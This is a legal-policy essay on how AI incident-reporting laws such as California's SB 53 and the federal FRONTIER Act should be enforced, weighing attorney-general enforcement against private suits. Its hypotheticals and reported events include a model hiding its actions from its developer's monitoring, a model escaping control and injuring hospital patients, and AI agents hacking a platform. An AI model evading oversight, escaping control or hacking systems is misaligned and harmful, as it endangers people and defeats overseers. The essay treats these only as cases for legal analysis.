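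If she is a contractor, her lawyer has to establish who employs her before she reports. She may have protection if a staffing agency placed her at the company, or if she works as an employee despite being called a contractor. If she is an independent contractor, the company can end her contract and she has no claim under either section. If she did the same work in New York, that state's Labor Law 740 could protect her, although she would have to tell the company first unless an exception applied.

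**If she tells a journalist** and no one else, neither California tier protects her. The company can fire her for the leak, and it might sue her for revealing trade secrets or breaking a confidentiality agreement. If she reports to the Attorney General on 25 November and speaks to the journalist a week later, her report stays protected. The company would then claim that it fired her for the interview, and would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her even without the report. It might well succeed if the interview was published under her name. If she had worked in the European Union and reported a breach of the AI Act to the AI Office on the same day, she could generally have gone to the press if three months passed without appropriate action, or sooner if the danger was imminent.

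## The case for enforcement by public authorities alone

The engineer in the hospital example calls the hotline of the Attorney General, the only official who can sue her employer for failing to report the incident. Supporters of exclusive public enforcement think the law should work this way. They see a missed incident report as a wrong against the public as a whole, and they think an official who answers to the public should decide what to do about it.

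Hardly anyone had to defend enforcement by public authorities alone while California was writing SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July hearing, notes that only the Attorney General could sue for the penalty but gives no reason in its discussion of enforcement. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and TechNet opposed the bill unless it was amended. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the Assembly's floor debate in September, quotes their letter at length. The quoted passages attack the penalties and deadlines but not private suits, which the bill did not allow outsiders to bring. The argument therefore draws partly on what these groups said about related questions and partly on judges and scholars who have written about private enforcement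 in general.

### Why one official should decide

It can be hard to judge whether an event was a critical safety incident. Suppose a model hides its actions from its developer's monitoring software for two days. The developer must report the deception only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. A court would need to know what the model could have done in those two days, whether other safeguards would have stopped it, and perhaps how its knowledge of pathogens compares with that of a weapons programme. Some of that information is classified. State officials can consult the federal government, since SB 53 lets them share incident reports with it. A private plaintiff would have to rely on hired experts, who may never see the relevant evidence.

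The argument from expertise supports a specialist regulator better than it supports California's Attorney General, who runs a general law office. The California Legislature's analysis includes an estimate by the Assembly's fiscal staff that hiring people to enforce SB 53 might cost the state's Department of Justice "in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars at a minimum". That would pay for one or two lawyers and probably no AI researchers. Also, not every case needs much expertise; the hospital case, for example, depends on an injury and two dates.

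Consistency is another reason to have a single enforcer. SB 53 relies on phrases that are new to the courts, such as "loss of control" of a model. Trade groups complained that the "inherently subjective" terms in its whistleblower section were open to differing interpretations, and asked for a bright-line rule. With private suits, a plaintiff in Los Angeles could argue that a developer discovers an incident when the first alarm goes off, while one in San Francisco could argue that discovery comes when an engineer reads the log. Developers wouldn't know which reading applied until an appeals court decided. An attorney general can settle on one reading, announce it and bring a test case. But the courts could still reject that reading, and the legislature removed the Attorney General's only rulemaking power under the bill, which was to update the definition of covered developers.

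A public enforcer can also decline a case that would do more harm than good. A safety team might spend two weeks containing an incident and file its report on day 18, three days late. The trade groups noted that a company may not have all the facts within 15 days. They asked for at least 60 days to "cure", or correct, a violation, and wanted the state to focus on "material failures to comply". An attorney general can grant all of this informally by not suing, but a plaintiff who stands to collect money has no such reason to hold back.

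The US Supreme Court made a constitutional version of this argument in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a case about errors in credit files. The majority wrote that private plaintiffs are "not accountable to the people" and that the executive branch decides how aggressively to pursue those who break the law. The decision limits who can sue in federal court, and state courts apply their own rules on standing, but the point about accountability also applies to state enforcement. Californians elect their attorney general and can vote out one who enforces SB 53 foolishly. They are much less likely to notice one who ignores a serious incident, because the reports are secret.

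If the hospital model's developer reports on day 40 instead of day 15, the state loses 25 days in which it could have warned other hospitals. All Californians share that loss, and nobody can say how much of it was theirs, so a court could not calculate damages, the usual remedy in a private suit. A penalty paid to the state fits better, as it does for a late tax return. The patient keeps his own claim for the injury.

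That reasoning is strongest when a model deceives its developer and hurts no one. It is weaker if a second hospital runs the same model and on day 30 suffers the same failure, which a timely warning could have prevented, because the lack of warning has then caused that hospital a specific loss. The argument is also a weak objection to citizen suits, in which a statute lets private persons enforce a public duty, because they usually seek an order or a penalty paid to the state instead of damages.

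#### Secrets and fees

A lawsuit brings discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents. In a suit over a frontier model, the company might have to hand over details of unfixed security flaws or even the model's weights. The trade groups were already uneasy about sending the Office of Emergency Services quarterly summaries of internal risk assessments. They warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain them and that, "without ironclad safeguards", transparency could make people less safe. If that worry is justified for a state agency, it is more justified for a plaintiff's law firm and its experts.

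But a suit about a late report needs the incident file and the emails about whether to report, and seldom the model's weights. Judges can also restrict who sees sensitive documents, and a suit by the Attorney General would involve discovery too. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on the most advanced AI models, would let developers make outside auditors inspect records on the premises and forbid them to copy or remove anything. A court could impose the same conditions on a plaintiff's expert. The risk from discovery justifies tight rules about evidence more than a complete ban on private suits.

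Supporters of public enforcement also distrust how private lawyers choose cases. A lawyer working for a share of the proceeds, or for fees that the losing company must pay, will look for violations that are cheap to prove, such as a wrong date on a form. A model's concealed deception may be far more dangerous, but proving it takes years of expert work, and the case could easily fail. Critics of private suits often cite litigation over biometric privacy in Illinois and over California's labour code as warnings. Some also fear that companies will report less if every report can become evidence against them.

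In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic argued that without the law, developers might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete, and that the bill would create "a level playing field". The playing field is level only if the enforcer treats similar companies alike. An attorney general has some reason to do so, whereas private lawyers would probably sue whichever developer could pay the most.

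### When private enforcers bring too many suits

Economists have a more precise version of the complaint about fees. Gary Becker and George Stigler are sometimes credited with it, though they favoured private enforcers in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974). They worried that an official on a fixed salary gains little from catching an offender and may gain a lot from taking a bribe. They reasoned that a private enforcer who could keep the fine would have a strong incentive to catch the offender and no reason to accept a bribe smaller than the fine.

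William Landes and Richard Posner argued in *The Private Enforcement of Law* (1975) that private enforcement could produce too much enforcement. Suppose the state wants companies that hide an incident to face an average penalty of $1 million. It could catch every offender and fine each one $1 million, or catch one in ten and fine that one $10 million. The average penalty is the same, but the second policy is cheaper because it needs far fewer investigators.

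Letting private enforcers keep the fine creates a problem because the same sum both punishes the offender and pays the enforcer. A $10 million fine would attract more enforcers than the state would have hired, and they might catch half of the offenders. The average penalty across all offenders would then be $5 million, five times what the state intended. Companies would respond by reporting every trivial malfunction or by abandoning useful work. The state could lower the fine to discourage enforcers, but it would then lose the saving that made a high fine attractive.

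The argument assumes that private enforcers can find more violations by spending more on the search. That is doubtful for AI incidents, because the evidence is usually inside the company. The argument also assumes that the fine is large and that the enforcer keeps all of it. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million, and a legislature could give the plaintiff a tenth of that or nothing. Finally, the argument compares private enforcers with a public agency that has the right budget and uses it well, but whether an agency would do so is part of the dispute.

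A. Mitchell Polinsky showed in *Private versus Public Enforcement of Fines* (1980) that private enforcement can also produce too few cases. Private enforcers have to cover their costs from the fines they collect, while the state can lose money on a case that deters other violations. Too few cases seems the more likely problem under SB 53, at least for incidents that are hard to prove, because penalties are capped at $1 million and experts are expensive. Simple paperwork violations could still attract too many suits.

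Matthew Stephenson proposes a compromise in *Public Regulation of Private Enforcement* (2005). He takes the objections to private suits seriously but would have legislatures let the responsible agency decide where to allow them. An agency could then allow suits over hidden injuries but not over late forms. California's law does not give any agency this power.

### What California and New York traded

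SB 1047, the vetoed forerunner of SB 53, had much larger penalties. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a developer whose model caused harm or an imminent danger could have owed up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train it, and up to 30 percent for a repeat offence. Because the bill covered models that cost over $100 million, the maximum for a first offence would have started at around $10 million. The Attorney General could also have sought damages and court orders. In his veto message, Newsom objected to which models the bill covered and to the lack of evidence behind its rules, but he also insisted that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable".

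Under SB 53 as it stood in July 2025, developers would have sent their incident reports directly to the Attorney General, who could sue them. The committee also proposed three levels of penalty. The lowest was for unknowing violations that endangered nobody, and a developer would have had 30 days after a notice from the Attorney General to fix the problem. The highest was for knowing violations that created a danger of death, serious injury or catastrophe. These provisions would have written into law some of the leniency that supporters of public enforcement otherwise expect from an official's judgment.

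By early September much of this had gone. The floor analysis lists amendments that:

- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
- dropped the independent audits due to start in 2030;
- ended the Attorney General's power to redefine which developers the law covers;
- limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm;
- moved developers' assessments of the risks from internal use out of public view.

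The reports now go to the Office of Emergency Services. The enacted law also omits a clause that would have stopped developers from using contracts to silence outside evaluators who wanted to go to the Attorney General. The trade groups did not get everything they wanted. The 30-day grace period and the penalty tiers were removed, and the groups still called a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error" excessive.

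Both the July version of the bill and the final law gave the Attorney General the exclusive right to sue for the penalty. The bargaining was over how much the Attorney General would know and how large the penalties would be. The case for public enforcement depends on an informed enforcer and penalties large enough to deter violations, and California gave up a good deal of this while keeping the Attorney General's right exclusive.

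New York made a similar bargain over penalties. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat, as the California committee noted that summer. Negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul reduced those maximums to $1 million and $3 million but kept the 72-hour deadline.

### The federal bills

The case for public enforcement alone depends on a strong public enforcer, and federal proposals come closer to providing one. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Under the draft, developers would have had 15 days to tell federal and state regulators about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer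 Protections for Three Years* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that the draft included penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. It also reported $300 million over three years for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that would oversee the system. That budget could pay for the expertise that California's estimates leave out.

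The draft would also have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models, an example of preemption (the displacement of state law by federal law). Trahan's office said that the draft would "federalize" the state incident laws, but the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that they would stay in force. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, told the newspaper that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Hendrix (2026) noted in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that two software industry associations supported the draft. The Democrats who lead a House commission on AI, however, rejected it as a basis for talks.

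The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills and introduced the one on frontier models, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. As in Illinois, a developer would have 72 hours to report an incident. The bill's definition of an incident is wider than California's and would include theft of a model's weights and any loss of control over a model, even if nobody was hurt. Reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

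The US Attorney General could sue for up to $1 million per violation and for an order to comply. Each day would count as a separate violation, so the maximum penalty would grow the longer a developer failed to report. The penalty would also apply to smaller frontier developers. The table compares the maximum penalties for a developer's first late report, filed 100 days after the deadline.

| Text | Maximum penalty | After 100 days |
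|---|---|---|
| SB 53 before the September 2025 amendments | $10 million | $10 million |
| SB 53 as enacted | $1 million | $1 million |
| RAISE Act as first passed | $10 million | $10 million |
| RAISE Act as amended | $1 million | $1 million |
| Great American AI Act draft | $1 million per day | About $100 million |
| FRONTIER Act | $1 million per day | About $100 million |

State attorneys general could opt in to receive the incident reports and sue under the federal law. This would create several public enforcers, so the bill has rules to keep them from contradicting each other. A state must normally notify the federal government before it sues. While the US Attorney General is suing a developer over a violation, no state can start a case over the same violation, and any state case already under way must pause. These rules keep most of the consistency of a single enforcer and still let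 a state act if the federal government does not.

A public authority could also suspend a model, which no private plaintiff could do. IAPP's *A view from DC* had pointed out that the June draft relied on private audits after training and gave no agency a veto over a model's release. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, if necessary before giving the developer a chance to respond. Violating such an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could bring up to ten years in prison.

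No clause in the bill allows or forbids outsiders to sue a developer over an unreported incident. Federal courts rarely find a private right of action in a statute that does not expressly create one, so outsiders probably could not sue. The bill would let a developer challenge a federal restriction that bypassed the bill's emergency procedure. It would also let people who suffer serious injury, or the families of those who die, sue one of the licensed auditors that would check the very largest developers, but only for wilful misconduct proved by clear and convincing evidence. The bill would shield those auditors from all other claims over a catastrophe.

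The public would not learn much either. When the sponsors introduced the bill, Rep. Lori Trahan's office quoted the Republican co-sponsor Erin Houchin as saying that incidents like an AI system's recent escape from its developer's testing environment "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Yet under the bill, developers' reports would stay confidential and no account of any single incident would be published. The Under Secretary would send Congress and the President an anonymised summary once a year, starting in 2028.

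#### Preemption and the November rewrite

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from enforcing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas, including incident reporting. One could argue from the word "new" that existing duties survive, but the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office states that the clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. On that reading, California's Attorney General could no longer enforce the state reporting duty. They could instead enforce the federal one, which carries much higher penalties, but the US Attorney General would have priority. The patient in the hospital example could still sue for negligence, because the bill preserves generally applicable law.

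In September Obernolte was hoping for a hearing in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Then the Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal law does (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*). She had not published the full text by the end of the month. According to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the new version would also expand incident reporting, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

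The revision could greatly affect private suits. A California law letting outsiders sue over unreported incidents would survive if Congress or the courts treated it as more protective. It might be preempted if "more protective" covered only developers' duties and not who can enforce them. The outcome depends on wording that Trahan has not yet released. CCIA, one of the groups that opposed SB 53, wants a single national rulebook and estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. That figure rests on the association's own assumptions about how quickly businesses would adopt AI, and it does not separate the cost of private suits from the cost of differing state rules.

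### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to monitor safety, and Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the arrangement. NDTV Profit reported that the Accord is voluntary and that no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

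The Accord has some of the same appeal as exclusive public enforcement. Specialists examine the models, secrets stay inside the company, and nobody sues over a late filing. It also took effect without an act of Congress. An auditor with full access might well find an incident the company had hidden.

But public enforcement needs a legal duty and an official who can punish a breach of it, and the Accord provides neither. If a company dismisses its auditor after an awkward finding, the Accord allows the government only to complain. The arguments for leaving the decision to sue to an attorney general's judgement all assume that the attorney general could sue, but the Accord provides no grounds for a case.

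Other laws could give the promises some force. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has brought cases over broken promises in privacy policies. SB 53 offers a more direct route, because California's Attorney General could enforce the Accord commitments that a large frontier developer copied into its published safety framework.

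## The case for a private right of action

If only an attorney general can sue, the law is enforced only when that office decides to act. Supporters of a private right of action think this leaves too much to one office. An attorney general may have too few staff to sue an AI company, may not understand the evidence, or may not want to sue a large employer in an election year. In the hospital example, the patient bears the injury, and supporters see no reason why his ability to sue should depend on an official's budget or willingness to act.

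The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis for an April hearing, gives some support to the point about expertise. It observed that most government bodies cannot properly evaluate frontier models without information from insiders. The committee was arguing for whistleblower protection, and the observation is weaker support for private suits, because a patient's lawyer starts out knowing even less than the Attorney General.

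Supporters reply that a lawsuit can itself uncover the facts, because once a case reaches discovery, a judge can order the company to produce its incident file and punish it for refusing. Lauren Henry Scholz's *Private Rights of Action in Privacy Law* (2022) makes this argument about privacy, saying that private suits draw on knowledge that regulators lack and that discovery makes companies answer for what they did. But discovery comes after the complaint, and a judge will dismiss a complaint that alleges too little. A hospital whose equipment failed can at least describe the failure, while a campaign group that merely suspects an unreported incident will seldom reach discovery.

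### Who wants private suits, and over what

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act on 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53. Their bill would let people sue in federal court when an AI system harms them. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, Hawley reasons that parents can sue the maker of a toy car that breaks and hurts their child, and that AI should be no different. Linda Lipsen of the American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group whose members would earn fees from such cases, argues there that people hurt by AI need access to a judge and jury. Encode AI, which has no such financial interest, endorsed the bill the same year it co-sponsored SB 53. It evidently saw private suits over harm as compatible with a reporting law that only the Attorney General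 enforces.

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share code. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Hawley argued that a failure like this would lead to recalls or lawsuits in other industries (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reported his prediction that developers would train their agents more carefully if they expected to pay for the agents' conduct. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, testified that state tort law could adapt to AI. He saw a problem with hacking laws, which can require proof of an intent that only humans have, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He urged Congress to make developers strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of carelessness.

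Two more proposals followed within days. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. It would make a developer civilly and criminally liable for failing to install reasonable safeguards when it knew or should have known that its agent could hack, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Trahan, whose FRONTIER Act relies on public enforcement for incident reports, proposed a separate CLAIM Act on 7 October. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) describes it as draft legislation on damages for people whom AI systems harm.

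Democrats are preparing further bills on company liability for January, when they take control of Congress, according to a Reuters report summarised in EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). Lau and colleagues put the new Senate at 56 Democrats to 44 Republicans, four short of the 60 votes most bills need to get past a filibuster. President Trump could also veto a bill.

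Gabriel Weil makes the most developed academic argument from deterrence in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A developer that caused a catastrophe would go bankrupt long before it had compensated everyone, so the prospect of paying damages deters it too little. Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. Plaintiffs would need to know how close the accident came to disaster, and a company that hides an incident keeps that information from them.

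All of these people discuss harm that a model causes. Few people have argued in any detail for allowing lawsuits over a missing report.

### What injury does silence cause?

Suppose a model escapes its developer's control at a hospital in Fresno on day 0 and injures a patient. The developer learns of this immediately, so its report is due on day 15. The developer files nothing and leaves the model running elsewhere. On day 30, the same fault injures a patient at a hospital in Oakland.

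The silence did not hurt anyone in Fresno. Even a report filed within the hour would have come too late. The Fresno patient can sue over the escape, but not over the missing report, unless he can point to some further loss that the report would have prevented. Only Oakland can say that a report would have spared it, and it would have to prove four things:

1. The Office of Emergency Services would have read the report and recognised a danger to other hospitals.
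2. A warning would have reached Oakland before day 30.
3. The hospital would have acted on the warning.
4. Its action would have prevented the injury.

SB 53 makes the early steps doubtful. The Office has to review the report, but it has no deadline and no duty to warn anybody. SB 53 lets it share reports with other parts of government and does not mention private hospitals, although a state health agency could presumably alert them without showing them the report.

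A civil plaintiff must show that her account is more likely true than not. If each of the four steps has an 80 percent chance of happening once the previous one has happened, the chance of all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent, and Oakland would lose. If the law instead required the developer to warn its customers directly, Oakland could assume that the warning would have arrived. Only the last two steps would then remain, and the chance would rise to 64 percent. So a duty to notify customers might help victims more than a right to sue over a report that goes to a state office.

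If the fault struck a hospital on day 10, the hospital could not complain about the developer's silence, because the developer's deadline would not yet have passed. If the 24-hour rule for imminent danger applied, even a hospital struck on day 3 could argue that a warning would have helped.

Courts have met the same problem in data breach cases. California requires companies to notify people when hackers take their personal information, and lets customers sue if a violation of that duty injures them. Federal courts applying the law have looked for harm caused by the delay rather than by the theft. Late notice could not have caused the loss of a customer whose account was emptied on the first day, who is in Fresno's position, but it could have caused the loss of a customer whose money was taken a month later while she was still waiting for the letter, who is in Oakland's.

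#### Fresno and Oakland under the AI LEAD Act

Both patients could sue under the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025). It would make a developer liable for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken express promise about the product, and strictly liable for a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous. The court could infer a defect from an accident of a kind that defects ordinarily cause, which would give some help to a patient without access to the developer's logs. The patient would have four years to sue from when he discovered, or should have discovered, both the harm and its cause, so a company could not use up that time by hiding the model's part in the accident.

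Oakland's complaint that nobody warned it is harder to bring under the bill. A claimant who relies on a failure to warn must show what the developer knew, or should have foreseen, when the product left its control. The bill's sponsors seem to have been thinking of products that leave a factory once. If Oakland installed the model on its own computers in January, an escape in Fresno in March comes too late to count. If the model runs on the developer's servers, a lawyer could argue that it has never left the developer's control, so what the developer knew in March counts.

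One clause could connect the bill to incident reporting. It treats a product that does not comply with an applicable product safety statute as defective with respect to the risks the statute was meant to reduce. Oakland's lawyer would argue that SB 53 is such a statute. The developer would answer that the clause covers noncompliant products, whereas SB 53 requires a company to file a report, and failing to file one does not change the model.

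The hospitals might not be able to sue. The bill's definition of a claimant includes corporations, and a heading refers to harm to a "business or consumer". But the section that grants the right to sue lists only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. This looks like a drafting mistake, though a court might apply the text as written.

The bill would also void contract terms that waive its protections, and it would leave stronger state laws in place. It would cover harm that happened before enactment, which may raise due process concerns, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems*. BillTrack50 lists the bill's referral to the Judiciary Committee as the last action. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and Durbin, who did not seek re-election, will not be in the Senate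 to reintroduce it.

### Four forms a private suit could take

A legislature that wanted outsiders to enforce the reporting duty would have to choose what kind of suit to allow.

| Form | Who could sue | What the court could award | What the statute must settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages | People whom a timely report would have spared | Their actual loss | Whether the plaintiff must prove that a report would have helped, or the court presumes it |
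| Fixed statutory damages | A group that the statute names, such as customers running the same model | A set sum each, without proof of the amount lost | The sum, a cap on the total, and whether each person or each day counts as a violation |
| Order to report | Users of the model, or anyone | An order to file the report, perhaps with legal costs | Who may ask, and whether a judge can read the incident file in private |
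| Citizen suit | Anyone affected, or anyone at all | An order, and a penalty paid to the state | Notice, when a state case blocks the suit, costs, and whether past violations count |

Damages would help only Oakland, and only if it could prove all four steps or the legislature excused it from proving some of them. When a developer misses its reporting deadline and the same fault then recurs, the legislature could require courts to presume that a report would have prevented the recurrence, unless the developer proves otherwise. That seems fair, since the developer chose not to report on time and so made it impossible to know what a report would have prevented.

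Fixed damages avoid the problem of proof but can produce very large totals. At $1,000 per claimant, the developer of a model with 3,000 business customers would owe $3 million for one unreported incident. If a million individual users could each claim, the developer would owe $1 billion, a thousand times SB 53's maximum penalty. A legislature would need to cap the total or define narrowly who can claim.

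A court order to report suits an incident with no victims, such as a model deceiving its developer. The plaintiff doesn't need to prove what the report would have prevented, because she wants the report itself. Her lawyer has little to gain financially, so the statute would have to provide for legal costs for anybody to bring such cases.

### The Clean Water Act as a model

American environmental law has the best-known citizen suits. Under the Clean Water Act of 1972, a factory that discharges waste into a river needs a permit, which limits how much of each pollutant it may release. Section 505 lets people whose interests the pollution may harm enforce those limits:

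- The plaintiff notifies the factory, the state and the federal Environmental Protection Agency, then usually waits 60 days.
- If the state or federal government sues over the violations and pursues its case diligently, the plaintiff cannot bring a suit of her own. She can join the government's case if it is in federal court.
- If neither does, she can seek an order and a penalty, which inflation adjustments have raised to more than $60,000 a day for each violation. The penalty goes to the US Treasury. The court can award her legal costs, but she gets no share of the penalty, as she would in a qui tam suit.
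- If the parties settle through a consent judgment, the Justice Department has 45 days to examine the terms.

This arrangement answers several of the objections to private suits. The public authority decides first whether to act, the government sees any settlement before the court approves it, and the plaintiff can't get rich from a trivial violation, although lawyers can still earn fees from one.

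Companies can also abuse the notice period. In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), a South Carolina waste plant that had received notice of a citizens' suit asked the state to sue it first. The company's own lawyer drafted the state's complaint, and the company paid the filing fee. The company and the state settled for $100,000 on the last day of the 60-day notice period. The trial court found that the state had not pursued the case diligently, let the citizens' suit go ahead, and eventually imposed a penalty of $405,800. A law on AI incidents would need the same diligence test. Otherwise, a developer that received a notice could ask a friendly attorney general for a small penalty to block a private suit.

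Plaintiffs under the Clean Water Act have another advantage that would be hard to reproduce. Permits require factories to sample their own waste and file the results, often monthly, in signed reports that the public can read. A plaintiff can compare the reports with the permit and count the violations, and a signed report showing a violation is close to an admission. In *Sierra Club v. Union Oil* (1987), a federal appeals court refused to let an oil company escape liability by arguing that its own samples had been wrong.

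Outsiders have no public record that would show them that an AI developer failed to report an incident. California keeps filed incident reports secret, and publishing them would not reveal an incident that nobody reported. A factory that must report every month leaves a visible gap when it skips a report, but an AI developer that files nothing all year may simply have had no incidents. A legislature could create a similar regular record by requiring every large developer to publish a signed statement each quarter of how many incidents it had reported, even if the number was zero. A false zero would itself be a violation, and a whistleblower or a hospital could compare the statement with what they knew.

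The wording of the right to sue also matters. The Clean Water Act allows suits against anyone "alleged to be in violation". In *Gwaltney v. Chesapeake Bay Foundation* (1987), the US Supreme Court relied on the present tense to hold that citizens cannot sue over wholly past violations. If California copied those words, a developer could hide an incident for a year, file its report after receiving a notice, and argue that it was no longer in violation. The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act are broader and allow suits over past violations if there is evidence that the company has repeated them.

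### Who would have standing

In federal court, a plaintiff must show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. *TransUnion v. Ramirez* shows how strictly courts apply this requirement to cases about information. A credit agency had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. Only the 1,853 whose reports the agency had sent to businesses had standing to seek damages for the inaccurate files. For the rest, the risk that someone might later read the error was not a concrete injury.

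Oakland has a concrete injury but would have difficulty proving its cause. Other hospitals that ran the faulty model through those 30 days without an accident are like the people whose files nobody read, and could not claim damages merely for having been in danger. A hospital that still faced imminent danger might get a court order.

Being denied information can itself be an injury that gives a person standing to sue. In *Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998), a group of voters wanted a pro-Israel lobbying organisation to disclose its donors and spending. The Supreme Court held that they had standing because, on their reading of the law, the public was entitled to that information, and it would help them vote. SB 53 entitles nobody outside government to see an incident report, so an outsider who is refused one has not been denied information she had a right to. She would have a stronger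 argument for standing if a large developer failed to publish its safety framework, because SB 53 requires publication.

The nearest precedent is *Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998). A Chicago manufacturer had for years failed to file required reports on its hazardous chemicals. An environmental group gave notice that it would sue under a federal law that allows citizen suits, and the company then filed all the overdue reports. The Supreme Court threw the case out because the group already had the reports, penalties paid to the Treasury would do nothing for it, and it had no evidence that the company would offend again. The company therefore escaped a penalty even though it complied only after it was caught. An AI developer that failed to report incidents could do the same in federal court, unless the plaintiff had suffered a loss of her own or could show that the violations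 were continuing.

State rules on who may sue can be looser than federal ones. California's constitution does not limit its courts to the "cases" and "controversies" that federal courts may hear, so the Legislature can largely decide who may sue. Under Proposition 65, a 1986 ballot measure on toxic chemicals, any person acting in the public interest can sue a company that fails to give a required warning. The plaintiff must first send a notice and wait 60 days, and the plaintiff's lawyer must certify that a suitable expert has reviewed the facts. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court let a mother sue an amusement park that had taken her son's thumbprint without the required consent, although she alleged no further harm.

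California could therefore let outsiders enforce SB 53's reporting duty without requiring them to prove an injury. A developer based in another state might move such a case to federal court. A federal judge who found that the plaintiff lacked standing would normally have to send the case back to state court rather than dismiss it.

### What California allowed for chatbots but not for frontier models

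California lawmakers were willing to allow some private suits against AI companies. On 13 October 2025, two weeks after he signed SB 53, Newsom signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or other relationships. Operators must have a protocol for conversations about suicide and must tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Anyone who suffers an "injury in fact" from a violation can sue for a court order, attorney's fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

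The difference may be due to who the victims are. Parents usually know which chatbot their child used and may have the conversations on a phone, while the hospital's patient may not know that an AI model was involved.

SB 243 also requires operators, from July 2027, to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on matters including how often they referred users to crisis services. A user who wanted to sue an operator for failing to report would need an injury that resulted from the missing report, which is also Oakland's problem. Copying SB 243's clause into SB 53 would help people in Oakland's position and hardly anybody else.

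According to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), SB 53 was introduced on 7 January 2025 and first amended on 27 February. The January text only declared an intention to legislate on AI safety, although a law firm's summary attributed a private right of action to the bill as introduced. In February the California Legislature added a right to sue for employees who suffered retaliation. The amended bill had no incident reporting duty, so nobody could sue over a missed report.

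The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that by July the bill included the reporting duty. But none of these versions gave outsiders a right to sue over an unreported incident. This could matter in court, because judges tend to infer more when lawmakers delete a provision than when they never write one.

### Substitutes in existing law

SB 53 preserves remedies under other laws, so a lawyer for Oakland would look for an existing claim. No court seems to have decided how any of the following claims fits with SB 53.

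California's Evidence Code lets a court presume negligence if the defendant broke a statute, the breach caused the injury, the statute was meant to prevent that kind of event, and the plaintiff belongs to the group it was meant to protect. The developer would cite the California Legislature's finding that reports exist to keep "public authorities" informed, and argue that the statute protects officials' access to information, not hospitals. Oakland would answer that the same finding mentions threats to the public, and that the act instructs courts to construe it liberally. Oakland would still have to prove all four conditions.

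Oakland may have a better claim outside SB 53. California courts have held that a manufacturer that learns of a danger after selling a product may have to warn its customers. A claim for failure to warn does not depend on the Office of Emergency Services, so Oakland need only show that it would have acted on a warning and avoided the accident. Courts have not settled how far this duty extends to an AI model that customers use over the internet.

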